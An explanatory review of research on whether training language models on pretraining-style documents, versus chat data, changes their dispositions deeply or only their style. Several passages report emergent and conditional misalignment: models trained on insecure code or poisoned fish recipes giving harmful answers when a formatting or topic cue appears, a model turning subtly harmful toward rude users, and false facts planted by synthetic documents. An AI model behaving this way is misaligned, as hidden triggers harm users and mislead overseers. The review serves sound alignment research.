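# Does matching the pretraining format make post-training changes shallow or deep?

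## Training formats and what counts as a deep change

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build it in two broad phases. During pretraining, it learns to predict ordinary writing, mostly from the web, until it can continue almost any passage. Post-training covers everything done afterwards to shape its behaviour, and turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

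Most post-training uses conversations marked up into user and assistant turns, but some now uses the pretraining format. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generates articles and stories in which an AI has the character the company wants, and trains the model to predict them like any other text. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic has used such methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

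Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training changes a model's dispositions or only its surface style. Dispositions are stable tendencies to act in a certain way across situations, including situations unlike the training data. Surface style is wording, tone and layout, which can change while the model's choices and knowledge stay the same.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

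A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. The quantity that training drives down is the next-token loss:

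$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j} m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The factor $m_j$ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it does not. In pretraining, every token counts. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so surprising tokens change the weights most. Setting $m_j$ to 0 is called masking. The model still reads a masked token as context for later ones, but is not trained to produce it.

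A model with only this training is a base model, and it continues text where an assistant would answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain, an internet gambling law and a remark about the Gregorian calendar, while Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

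Many developers now add a phase called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, though the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any intermediate phase on more specialised data, such as code or mathematics, with general text mixed in. The phase is usually much shorter than pretraining. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly released models, lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, then 50 or 100 billion more to help the models handle longer texts.

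Alignment midtraining is meant to influence a model's values and conduct. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training a base model, generally before it learns to converse, on pretraining-style documents with alignment-relevant content and no user or assistant turns. It is one kind of document training, which is further next-token training on texts that teach a chosen fact, rule or trait. Another kind is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), in which a second model writes the texts as though a chosen claim were true. Researchers often apply SDF to a model that is already an assistant.

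Supervised fine-tuning on conversations keeps the pretraining loss formula but changes which tokens count toward it. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) describes the usual practice, which is to compute loss only on tokens between the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the marker that opens the user's next turn. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that predicting the user's question wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise prompts. Researchers have varied this convention. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also counts the user's instruction and leaves out only the template markers, while *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) covers 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens, so a token can count partially toward the loss.

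In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of imitating given text. A second model that has learned human preferences may rate the responses, or an automatic check may test a sum or a program. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. According to Lambert, fine-tuning updates the model token by token towards given text, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback works on whole responses and also teaches the model which ones to avoid.

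Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can carry out any of these later stages while training far fewer parameters. It freezes the original weights and learns an addition to them, called an adapter. A weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank $r$ of 32 means training about 262,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Much of the research on document training uses such adapters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, describes next-token training on synthetic documents with an adapter of rank 64.

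### One lesson in four forms

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to admit when it does not know something. The lesson could take any of these forms.

| Form | Text | Tokens that carry loss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "If you are not sure of a fact, say so plainly." The developer places this before the conversation. | None. The weights stay as they were. |
| Text behind a conditioning token | A marker that signals candid writing, then: "The records for the footbridge are incomplete, so I can't give the year it opened." | Every token after the marker. The developer usually masks the marker itself. |
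| News article about an AI | "Librarians in the county have grown fond of their new AI system for an odd reason: it tells them when it doesn't know. Last week it declined to guess the age of a footbridge." | Every token, including any headline. |
| User and assistant exchange | In the user's turn, a question about the year the footbridge opened. In the assistant's turn: "I don't know. The county archive may hold the building records." | The assistant's words. The developer masks the question and the markers before the answer. |

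A system prompt can also stand in front of training examples. The replies then carry the loss and the prompt only supplies context.

Masking a conditioning token lets the model learn what kind of text follows the token without learning to write the token itself. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) places phrases such as "a good answer is" and "a bad answer is" before better and worse texts, masks them, and supplies the favourable one when the model is in use. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, put a fixed, masked tag before every synthetic document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two steps, their models too often mentioned the taught fact when answering unrelated questions.

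### What "matching the format" can mean

The phrase "pretraining format" covers four separate choices. The first is whether the text is running prose or short questions and answers. The second is which tokens count toward the loss. The third is the training stage, since either a raw base model or a finished assistant can be trained on the same article. The fourth is whether the text describes the behaviour, as the librarians' article does, or demonstrates it, as the assistant's reply does.

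Training text can read like ordinary prose and still sit inside a chat template, as it does in the main experiments of *Story Imprinting* (2026). In these, a user asks for a story, the assistant replies with one of several hundred words, and loss is computed only on the assistant's message. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful person who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. So a trait can pass from narrative prose into conversation even when the prose is inside a chat template. In a further experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base was trained on similar stories as plain text, and traits again passed to characters that resembled those in the stories. Because the two experiments used different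 models, they can't show whether the chat template weakens the effect.

*The Future of Facts* (2026), by contrast, wraps plain factual sentences as user messages and never uses the assistant's turn. Training on the bare sentences had badly damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, and training on question-and-answer versions, with loss only on the answers, had not produced strong results either. Evidently, the wrapper and the placement of the loss can each affect the outcome even when the facts stay the same.

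The training stage varies just as much. Slocum and colleagues use a pretraining-style loss on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which can already hold a conversation, while Baines and colleagues train base models on their documents and teach conversation afterwards. Both methods count as document training, but a result from one may not hold for the other.

Documents can also contain demonstrations. An article that quotes an AI's answer in full teaches much as a chat example does. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented rulebook, or charter, for AI dispatchers who assign crews to trading runs, using documents that included many worked cases of dispatchers following it. When they replaced the worked cases for two rules with the same amount of description, and the later fine-tuning did not cover those two rules, the models followed those rules less often.

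Most comparisons between documents and conversations change several of these things together. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to show compassion for animals, once with about 2,500 documents and once with a similar number of question-and-answer pairs. The document model scored 76.8% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, and the other model scored 40.4%. But the documents were far longer, and the loss covered every token in them, while in the question-and-answer pairs it covered only the replies, which averaged 74 tokens. The document model therefore learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million. The content also differed. The documents were institutional reports linking welfare to good results, while the question-and-answer pairs gave compassionate answers. Brazilek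 and Tidmarsh acknowledge that, because of these confounds, the gap cannot be credited to the data's structure alone.

Kutasov and colleagues come closer to a matched test. For each document, they had Claude write a question that a lightly rephrased version of the document would answer. They then trained separate models on the documents and on the question-and-answer pairs, so the content was nearly the same in both formats.

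Who wrote the training data may also matter. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that can appear after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), model-written instruction-and-response pairs on the relevant topics produced it in instruction-tuned models, but human-written documents on those topics did not. It is unclear whether the format or the machine phrasing made the difference.

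### Five tests of depth

Depth here means five measurements, which can give different results. Slocum and colleagues proposed three for facts taught to a model: whether the fact generalises, whether it holds up when challenged, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents things it knows. The other two measure what happens when training continues.

- Generalisation: the behaviour appears in situations unlike the training data. After teaching the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, Slocum and colleagues asked for tasks such as code for a smart oven.
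- Resistance to pressure: the behaviour holds when a user argues against it or a prompt tells the model to doubt what it has learned. One version is a four-turn debate with an opposing model.
- Survival of further training: the behaviour remains after fine-tuning on something else. The return of earlier behaviour after a small amount of such fine-tuning is called reversal.
- Steering of later learning: the earlier lesson changes what the model takes from later examples, or how fast. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o first trained on descriptions of a fictional chatbot that favours words beginning with vowels. It then needed four rounds of practice on examples to reach a level that an untreated copy reached after seven.
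- Internal representation: a probe, which is a simple classifier, can find the taught content in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

A change can seem deep on one test and shallow on another, as three hypothetical assistants show. The first is trained on conversations about history to admit uncertainty. It also admits uncertainty about chemistry and tax law, so the lesson generalises, but when a user writes "you know this, just give me the number", it makes one up. The second still admits uncertainty to that user, but stops doing so after a developer fine-tunes it on a thousand recipes. The third ends every reply with "I may be wrong" and keeps doing so through any amount of further training, but it states false dates as often as before, so the change is durable but only stylistic.

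The later-learning test can detect a change that the behavioural tests miss. For example, a model trained on articles about candid AIs may still answer as confidently as before. But if a developer then fine-tunes it on a few short replies that could illustrate either candour or brevity, it may begin to admit doubt, while a model that wasn't trained on the articles only becomes terse. Internal evidence can also differ from behaviour, as when a probe detects uncertainty in the activations of a model that then answers confidently.

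Real models show similar inconsistencies. Slocum and colleagues describe a model that used a false inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when they asked it to criticise a text. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, early models could list the traits described in their training documents before they reliably showed those traits in conversation. What a model says about its values in an interview is therefore weak evidence of how it will act.

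The size of a change in the weights also doesn't determine whether the change is deep. An adapter such as LoRA restricts the form of the change but can still have a large effect on behaviour. Baines and colleagues used LoRA for their last stage of fine-tuning, and when they replaced 164 of its 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit, the rate of charter-following choices fell from 90% to 13%. They also updated all the weights of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on up to 50 million tokens of midtraining and found no effect on its behaviour in the task.

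Researchers have two opposed expectations about training formats. One is that training on documents changes a model more deeply than training on chat. Kutasov and colleagues argue that a model acquires most of its knowledge from documents and so takes in new ones as knowledge, whereas a chat example might teach it only that the assistant tends to make such claims. The persona selection model, which *Social Priors* (2026) mentions, fits this view, because if post-training selects among characters the model learned in pretraining, documents can change which characters are available. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that chat training mostly adds style to existing abilities, fits it too. The other expectation is that because conversations and reinforcement learning come last and train behavior directly, what the documents taught fades or survives only as knowledge the model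 no longer acts on. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after reasoning post-training, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh's document-trained model lost its significant lead after training on 5,000 unrelated samples. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits persisted through reinforcement learning, though they do not fully understand why documents worked better than chat.

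## Why the format of training text might matter

A language model can write as many different kinds of people, and the text it has read so far affects which kind it writes as. Both expectations about format build on this fact, which a mixture model states precisely. Let $z$ be a persona, meaning a kind of writer or speaker with characteristic habits. The probability that the model continues text $x$ with response $y$ is then

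$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The weight $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of persona $z$ given the text so far, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that this persona would write $y$. The same formula works if $z$ is a task, such as translating or summarising.

Training can change the formula's weights (selection) or what a persona writes (content). A network has no separate parts for the two, so the formula describes the network's behaviour but not how the network produces it.

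### A worked example

Suppose a model has two personas. The careful one usually admits when it doesn't know something, and the careless one usually guesses. Before training, the careful persona has a weight of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the careful persona divided by its probability under the careless one.

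Suppose chat training multiplies the odds by 81, but only in chats. The odds there become 81 to 9, a weight of 90%. A user then writes "just give me the number", which is 81 times as likely in text where the careless persona is speaking. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/81, and the weight returns to 10%. In plain text, the weight stays at 10% throughout. The table compares this with training that multiplies the odds by 81 everywhere.

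| Context | Before training | After a shift in chats only | After a shift in all contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Plain text with the cue | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chat | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Chat with the cue | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |

The broader shift carries the lesson into plain text, but the cue undoes it just as easily.

Changing a persona's content has a different effect from changing its weight. Suppose the careful persona admits ignorance 95% of the time and the careless one 20%. Raising the careful persona's weight to 90% makes the model admit ignorance in 87.5% of chats. Training could reach the same figure without changing the weights by teaching the careless persona to admit ignorance 87% of the time. The two models would look identical in ordinary chats, but with the cue, the first would drop to 27.5% while the second would stay at about 87%, because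 both of its personas now usually admit ignorance.

### Evidence that models work this way

Researchers first used the mixture idea to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 ranks "Polish" as the most likely next word. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that this ability comes from predicting coherent documents. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers what kind of document it is reading can therefore predict the rest better, and examples in a prompt trigger the same inference.

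In Xie and colleagues' analysis, a rival concept's weight relative to the correct one changes with the number of examples $n$ roughly as $e^{n r}$, where $r$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r$ is −0.5, ten examples cut the rival's relative weight to 0.7% of its starting value. Format matters because a prompt strings together unrelated sentences, which ordinary text rarely does. They proved that the model still reaches the best possible prediction if each example carries more information about the concept than the unusual format removes. Small networks trained on synthetic data learned in context as the theory predicts, and the hidden concepts in the data were crucial to this. The proof assumes that the model has learned its pretraining distribution perfectly, and it does not cover training that changes the weights.

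In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the odds formula on modern chat models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular persona, such as one that believes life has no meaning. They also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations. They treated the examples as evidence and the steering as a change in the prior odds, so the two effects add on a log scale. The fitted formula predicted the probability of persona-matching answers on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. It needed one adjustment because evidence accumulated more slowly than the number of examples.

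*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this reasoning to training. It argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the strictest version of this account, called "fine-tuning = conditioning", each training example is evidence about who is speaking, and it shifts weight toward hypotheses that predicted the response and away from those that predicted the opposite.

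On this account, documents can shape the Assistant's behavior without demonstrating it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, though it had seen no demonstrations of this. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that a direction in the activations that marks the Assistant's identity already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters. Training may also select an honest persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on one set of facts made a model more truthful about unrelated facts, as if the training had strengthened a truthful persona.

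Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version somewhat too strong, and later experiments support that judgment. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on code with security flaws, then asked each to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. The models' answers became cruder and less consistent, whereas they should have stayed much the same if training had only selected a new default persona. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before training and 73% afterwards. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so even harmless fine-tuning changed how the model portrayed characters. None of the four models trained on insecure code lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

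Selection also depends on how the weights are updated. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5 models, LoRA training moved internal representations towards a misaligned persona, while training all the weights moved them away from it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a 32-billion-parameter model, with identical data, starting weights and chat template. A fair comparison of formats therefore has to use the same update method for both.

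### Why familiar text might leave a shallow change

A model learns little from text it already predicts well. For a single token, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. Its magnitude is 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01, but 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9. Since a pretrained model predicts ordinary prose well, training on documents might produce small updates that later training easily outweighs.

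The kernel view of fine-tuning describes how such updates spread. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, start from a first-order expansion, which treats the model's output as a straight-line function of its weights near their pretrained values $\theta_0$:

$$f(\xi;\theta) \approx f(\xi;\theta_0) + \langle \nabla f(\xi;\theta_0),\, \theta - \theta_0 \rangle$$

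Here $f(\xi;\theta)$ is the output on text $\xi$, and the gradient $\nabla f$ records how sensitive that output is to each weight. If the gradients also stay nearly constant during training, one step of gradient descent on a training text $\xi_t$ changes the output on any other text $\xi$ by

$$\Delta f(\xi) \approx -\eta\, \chi_t\, K(\xi, \xi_t), \qquad K(\xi, \xi_t) = \langle \nabla f(\xi;\theta_0), \nabla f(\xi_t;\theta_0) \rangle$$

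The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The factor $\chi_t$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, so it is near zero when the model already predicts the training text well. The kernel $K$ is large when the two texts depend on the same weights in the same way. Format could thus affect both how much the model learns from a text, through $\chi_t$, and how much that learning changes its output on other texts, through $K$.

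Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if $\chi$ shrinks to zero as the pretrained network becomes infinitely wide, which means a large enough model could already do the task with a suitable prompt. They proved that fine-tuning on a natural task follows the kernel equations, under some technical conditions on the network. They tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a masked language model, which fills in blanks instead of continuing text. To classify a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank after the review, and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

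The experiments covered 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. The kernel alone came close to the accuracy of real fine-tuning on 12 of them, and on eight, training consistently behaved as the equations predict. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with a fill-in prompt, it trailed by up to 16 points without one. The kernel also did badly where the prompt was unnatural. In one such task, the only cue for classifying a question was a colon, and in two others the label "Maybe" produced ungrammatical sentences.

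These results support the claim that a familiar format requires a smaller adjustment, but they come from short training runs on one small model that sorted text into categories. Even in that setting, the pattern had exceptions. On two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, the pretrained model did much better than chance but the kernel failed, while on two similar tasks the model started near chance and the kernel succeeded.

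Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that the linear approximation stays accurate when a penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. They note that fine-tuning without this penalty does not always fit the approximation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that language model fine-tuning is nearly linear, but argues that other aspects of deep learning need a nonlinear theory. Training on millions of tokens of documents may well fall outside the range where the linear approximation is accurate.

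The argument from small gradients is also incomplete, because a document in a familiar format can make an unfamiliar claim. In an article stating that cakes bake at 450°F, most words are easy to predict, but the number is not, so it produces a large loss. Training on the article may therefore mostly teach the model the new claim, whereas a base model's first conversations also teach it layout and tone. The argument works better for content that the model already predicts fairly well, such as an article in which an AI is polite.

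### Why chat markers might confine a lesson

Every conversation in chat training contains the same markers, so a model can fit the data by changing its behaviour only after those markers. Documents don't contain them, so the model must link what it learns from documents to something else. This is the main theoretical reason to expect documents to change a model more deeply.

The markers make this confinement possible but not certain. Chat training doesn't directly constrain what the model does in plain text, so the result there depends on how much the two contexts share, which $K$ measures. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) gave eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with up to 9 billion parameters, prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?" and counted disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Base models gave disclaimers in 12% of responses. Instruction-tuned models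 gave them in 36% without the chat template and in 53% with it.

If the base models' rate is the starting point for both contexts, training multiplied the odds of a disclaimer by about four in plain text and about eight in chats. Real training therefore falls between the two kinds of shift in the worked example. The models' activations were also in between. Without the template, the instruction-tuned model's activations were on average 38% of the way from the base model's activations to its own activations with the template. But disclaimers are a verbal habit, and a disposition might spread differently.

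Marks and colleagues also found that some post-training changes in Claude models were confined to the chat format while others spread beyond it. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, it continued the line as part of a programming notebook file, much as a base model might. But some preferences also affected text outside the assistant's turns. In one test, a user announces a coin flip that will decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a request to help poison a city's water. When the model had to complete the user's sentence, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model gave the two results about equal probability. The coin-flip prompt still had dialogue markers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time it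 had to continue a plain list of instructions for making anthrax.

The template can also affect which ideas a model produces. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) examined 14 models' responses to a request for a metaphor about time. With chat templates, most compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, the models also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

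A trained behavior is most likely to stay confined to contexts like its training examples when the training data contains a contrast. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. With a system prompt requesting answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the code examples, the rates were 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1.

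Another of their experiments weakens the case for training on documents, because the cue that triggered misaligned answers was a topic. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. Documents also have topics, as well as genres and habits of phrasing, so a model trained on news reports about candid AIs could learn to be candid only in news reports. The case for documents is therefore stronger when they teach the same lesson but vary in every other way.

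### Forgetting as a change of task

If post-training mostly selects among abilities the model already has, an ability that seems lost may still be there. Kotha and colleagues (2023) studied forgetting as a change in which task the model infers from a prompt. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that a different prompt can restore abilities that fine-tuning appeared to remove. In the mixture model, fine-tuning has shifted the weight $p(z \mid x)$ away from the old task, but $p(y \mid x, z)$ for that task still contains the ability.

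A little retraining can also bring an ability back. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learned one task and then another. At various points during the second task, the researchers retrained the model for one pass on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when they did this within the first 150 steps of the second task, and to 96% when they did it at the end. The same effect may explain some cases of reversal.

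Palit and colleagues showed that forgetting can involve both kinds of change at once. They trained a network on two sets of invented biographies, then on new biographies whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined steadily from the start.

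They traced the collapse to a shift that the old facts shared. In a simplified version of the network, the internal representations of all facts share a component of strength $\alpha$. Learning new facts pushes the old ones in a common direction, at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. This shifts the output towards the new answers but barely alters the old facts' positions relative to one another, so the information survives. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in a small transformer, and removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. Smaller changes specific to each fact built up separately and caused the lasting loss.

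The common shift resembles selection, and the slow loss resembles a change in content. If this comparison holds for dispositions, later chat training could hide a trait taught through documents without erasing it. Document training could also hide an older trait that later returns.

### Observations that would separate the two cases

The argument from familiar text is about how large a change is, while the argument from chat markers is about how widely it spreads. Both could be right, in which case training on documents would produce a small change in every context. The two arguments lead to different predictions about the following observations.

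| Experiment | Prediction if familiar text leaves only a small change | Prediction if chat markers confine lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the same content in both formats, with equal starting loss and equal numbers of tokens that carry loss | The difference between formats disappears | The document-trained model still shows the behaviour in more contexts |
| Test both models with the chat template removed | The document-trained model shows little of the behaviour with or without the template | The chat-trained model loses much more of the behaviour than the document-trained one |
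| Continue with chat training on an unrelated subject | The documents' lesson fades in chats and plain text alike | It fades in chats but persists in plain text |
| Place the same documents inside a chat template, with the loss on the same tokens | The lesson becomes stronger if the template makes the text less predictable | The lesson appears less often outside chats |

Arguing with the model, or adding a cue such as "just give me the number", would not settle the question. In the worked example, the cue undid a shift in the weights equally well in chats and in plain text, but it did not undo a change in content. Neither argument about format predicts which of these two kinds of change the training will produce.

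## How much of chat training is style

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, the proposal that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. In the mixture model, this would mean that chat training changes the weights of the personas but not their content. That would support the expectation that lessons taught through chat stay shallow.

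### One thousand examples

If the hypothesis is correct, a small number of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and took the other 50 from an existing dataset. The prompts varied widely, but the answers shared the tone of a helpful assistant.

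Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, but more examples alone did not.

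LIMA learned how to answer more reliably than it learned when to refuse. Only 13 of its training examples involved harmful requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit.

These results support the hypothesis only indirectly. Learning from few examples shows that the change was easy to make, but it could still be large. People choosing between two answers may also reward good presentation, which is what chat training provides according to the hypothesis.

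### Comparing the two models token by token

A more direct test compares a chat model with its own base model at every token. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did this in four steps:

1. Give the chat model a question and record its answer, always taking its most probable token.
2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the question and everything the chat model had written so far.
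3. Sort the base model's possible next tokens by probability, and find the rank of the token the chat model chose.
4. Call the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is lower.

Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Two other pairs of models also had few shifted positions. The shifted tokens mostly reflected style or caution, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and most of the facts about its size were at unshifted positions. The two models also became more alike as an answer went on. After about the fifth token, the chat model's choice had an average rank below 5 in the base model's list.

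The second step makes the models look more similar than they are, because the base model always continues from the chat model's words. Suppose a user asks when a footbridge opened. The base model would start with "The" and go on to guess a year, while the chat model replies, "I don't know. The county archive may hold the building records." Given "I don't", the base model will probably also continue with "know", and the rest of the reply may be fairly predictable too. The test would then count only one or two tokens as shifted and roughly 90% of the reply as unchanged, even though the base model on its own would have given a year.

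Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. If chat training raises the probability of the base model's top-ranked token from 40% to 99%, the position still counts as unshifted, but a user who samples several answers would notice the difference.

### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour without any training. Their method, URIAL, places a system prompt and three fixed examples, totalling 1,011 tokens, before the user's question. The example answers engage with the question, list points in detail and end with a summary. One responds to a request for help with torture by explaining the ethical problem and suggesting something constructive.

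GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary questions for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT rated answers to 200 harmful questions for safety. The table shows the average score across six qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Simple question template | URIAL with three examples | Chat-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
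| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

With a standard set of three plainly written examples, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18, lower than with URIAL. URIAL added a system prompt as well as better style, so the whole gain can't be credited to style. URIAL's safety score on the same model was 4.29, compared with 1.57 for the simple template and 5.00 for the chat version. Using eight examples raised it to 4.97.

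A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the base models must already have been able to produce these answers. This is good evidence that an assistant persona exists before chat training, but weaker evidence about what chat training does, since prompting a model and changing its weights can produce similar answers to ordinary questions and still differ under pressure. The open models were also weak at mathematics and coding, with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues say these tasks may still need training.

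### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether performance really levels off after a few examples. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

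$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 4, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.8. This law must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it held over the tested range.

They then had GPT-4o classify the errors that Llama 3 models made after different amounts of training. Formatting errors had largely levelled off by 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. A developer who only glanced at the answers after 100 examples might therefore think training had finished.

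The result that most weakens the earlier evidence comes from Raghavendra and colleagues, who trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it rated the LIMA-trained model's answer better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's better 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o rated the more accurate model higher on multi-step questions, so this bias isn't universal. Still, a model can be rated highly in LIMA's or URIAL's evaluations despite much worse reasoning.

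These findings show that a few examples are not always enough, but they don't show whether more training builds a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable. The models that started out better at a task also stayed ahead at every amount of training, as one would expect if pretraining supplies much of the ability.

### What a new output layer can reproduce

The last step in a language model computes a score for every possible next token. The scores are $Wh$, where $h$ is the state produced by the earlier layers and $W$ is a matrix called the output layer. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) used this structure in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* to separate a shallow part of chat training from the rest.

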